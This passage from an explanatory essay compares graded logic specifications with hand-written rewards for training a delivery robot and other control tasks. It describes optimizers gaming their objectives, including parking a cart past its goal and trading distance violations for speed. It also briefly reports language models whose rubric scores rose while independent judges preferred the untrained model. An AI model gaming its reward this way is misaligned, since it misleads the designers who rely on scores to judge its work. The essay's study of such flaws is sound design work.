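A designer can get this benefit without training on the formula, as Bernini and colleagues did. Training on the formula also makes a good score weaker evidence about everything the formula leaves out, even though a positive margin on the exact formula still proves that the measured distance stayed above 2 m. A robot that meets all three limits is probably driving sensibly if it never trained on them, but if it did, it may have found a strange way to comply. Similarly, some language models' rubric scores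 rose with training while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Formulas also help locate failures. The designer can trace Run C's -0.1 to the distance requirement and the moment the robot passed the person. Logging each term of the hand-written reward separately would work almost as well here, because the distance penalty begins at the limit. It would work less well for the toaster robot, whose hand-written reward contained the distance to the toaster but no threshold, so no value of that term marks a failure.

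The third argument is that when the score is a minimum, the optimizer can't make up for a violation by doing better on another requirement in the same run. Under the hand-written reward, the robot loses 0.4 points for 10 cm of intrusion and recovers them by arriving 4 seconds sooner. If the penalty were raised to 100 points per metre, the robot would have to arrive 100 seconds sooner to make up for the same intrusion, but it would still come 1 cm too close to save more than 10 seconds.

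This protection comes from the rule for combining requirements. A designer can use the same rule in a hand-written reward by setting the total to zero whenever the robot breaks a limit. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors work similarly: after a run violates a safety formula, its reward stays at a fixed value of zero or less until the end. Neither version prevents trade-offs between runs, so an optimizer that averages over many deliveries can still choose the car park.

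### What remains hand-made

A formula omits any requirement its author forgot, such as keeping the parcel on board. The hand-written reward might do better if it gives its 10 points when a scanner at the door reads the parcel's label, but it might do just as badly if it gives them for arrival alone.

Formulas may be easier to review than hand-written rewards. In the reward-machine paper, the printed conditions for the middle region require the signal to be both at least 2 and at most -2, which is impossible, though the reported success rates suggest that the code uses the intended conditions. A careful reader can find this kind of contradiction, while a badly chosen coefficient in a sum is harder to notice because no single value is plainly wrong. But even a sound score for the printed formula would measure the wrong requirement. None of these studies tested whether reviewers find more mistakes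 in formulas than in reward code.

The basic measurements in a graded specification are also designed by hand. The CartPole formula is meant to hold the cart at position 2 without drift in either direction, but it grades position by dividing it by 2. As printed, this gives 1 at the goal and 1.15 at position 2.3. Unless the code caps the value, a strong optimizer would park the cart beyond the goal. The true/false version avoids this flaw by requiring the cart to be within 0.1 of the goal. For the delivery robot, both kinds of score depend on the same camera, so neither accounts for a person hidden behind a hedge.

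Designers also choose the scales. The CartPole specification gives the position requirement a weight of 2 and the balance requirement a weight of 4. For the toaster robot, Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper reading by hand to match the other quantities. In a hand-written sum, these choices appear as coefficients that the author has to think about, but when a specification takes the minimum of its requirements' scores, the choice of units can hide them.

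For the delivery robot, these arguments favor using a graded specification for some requirements and a hand-written reward for others. Keeping 2 m away and arriving within 60 s are limits that a run either meets or breaks, so the designer can write them as formulas and require a small positive margin on each. Energy use and smooth driving have no natural limit, so a hand-written reward can use them to rank the runs that meet those margins. The designer can keep other formulas, such as "the parcel stays on board", out of training and use them only to grade finished runs. If the robot fails one of these, the designer can add that requirement to the training objective, but will then need a new check to replace it.
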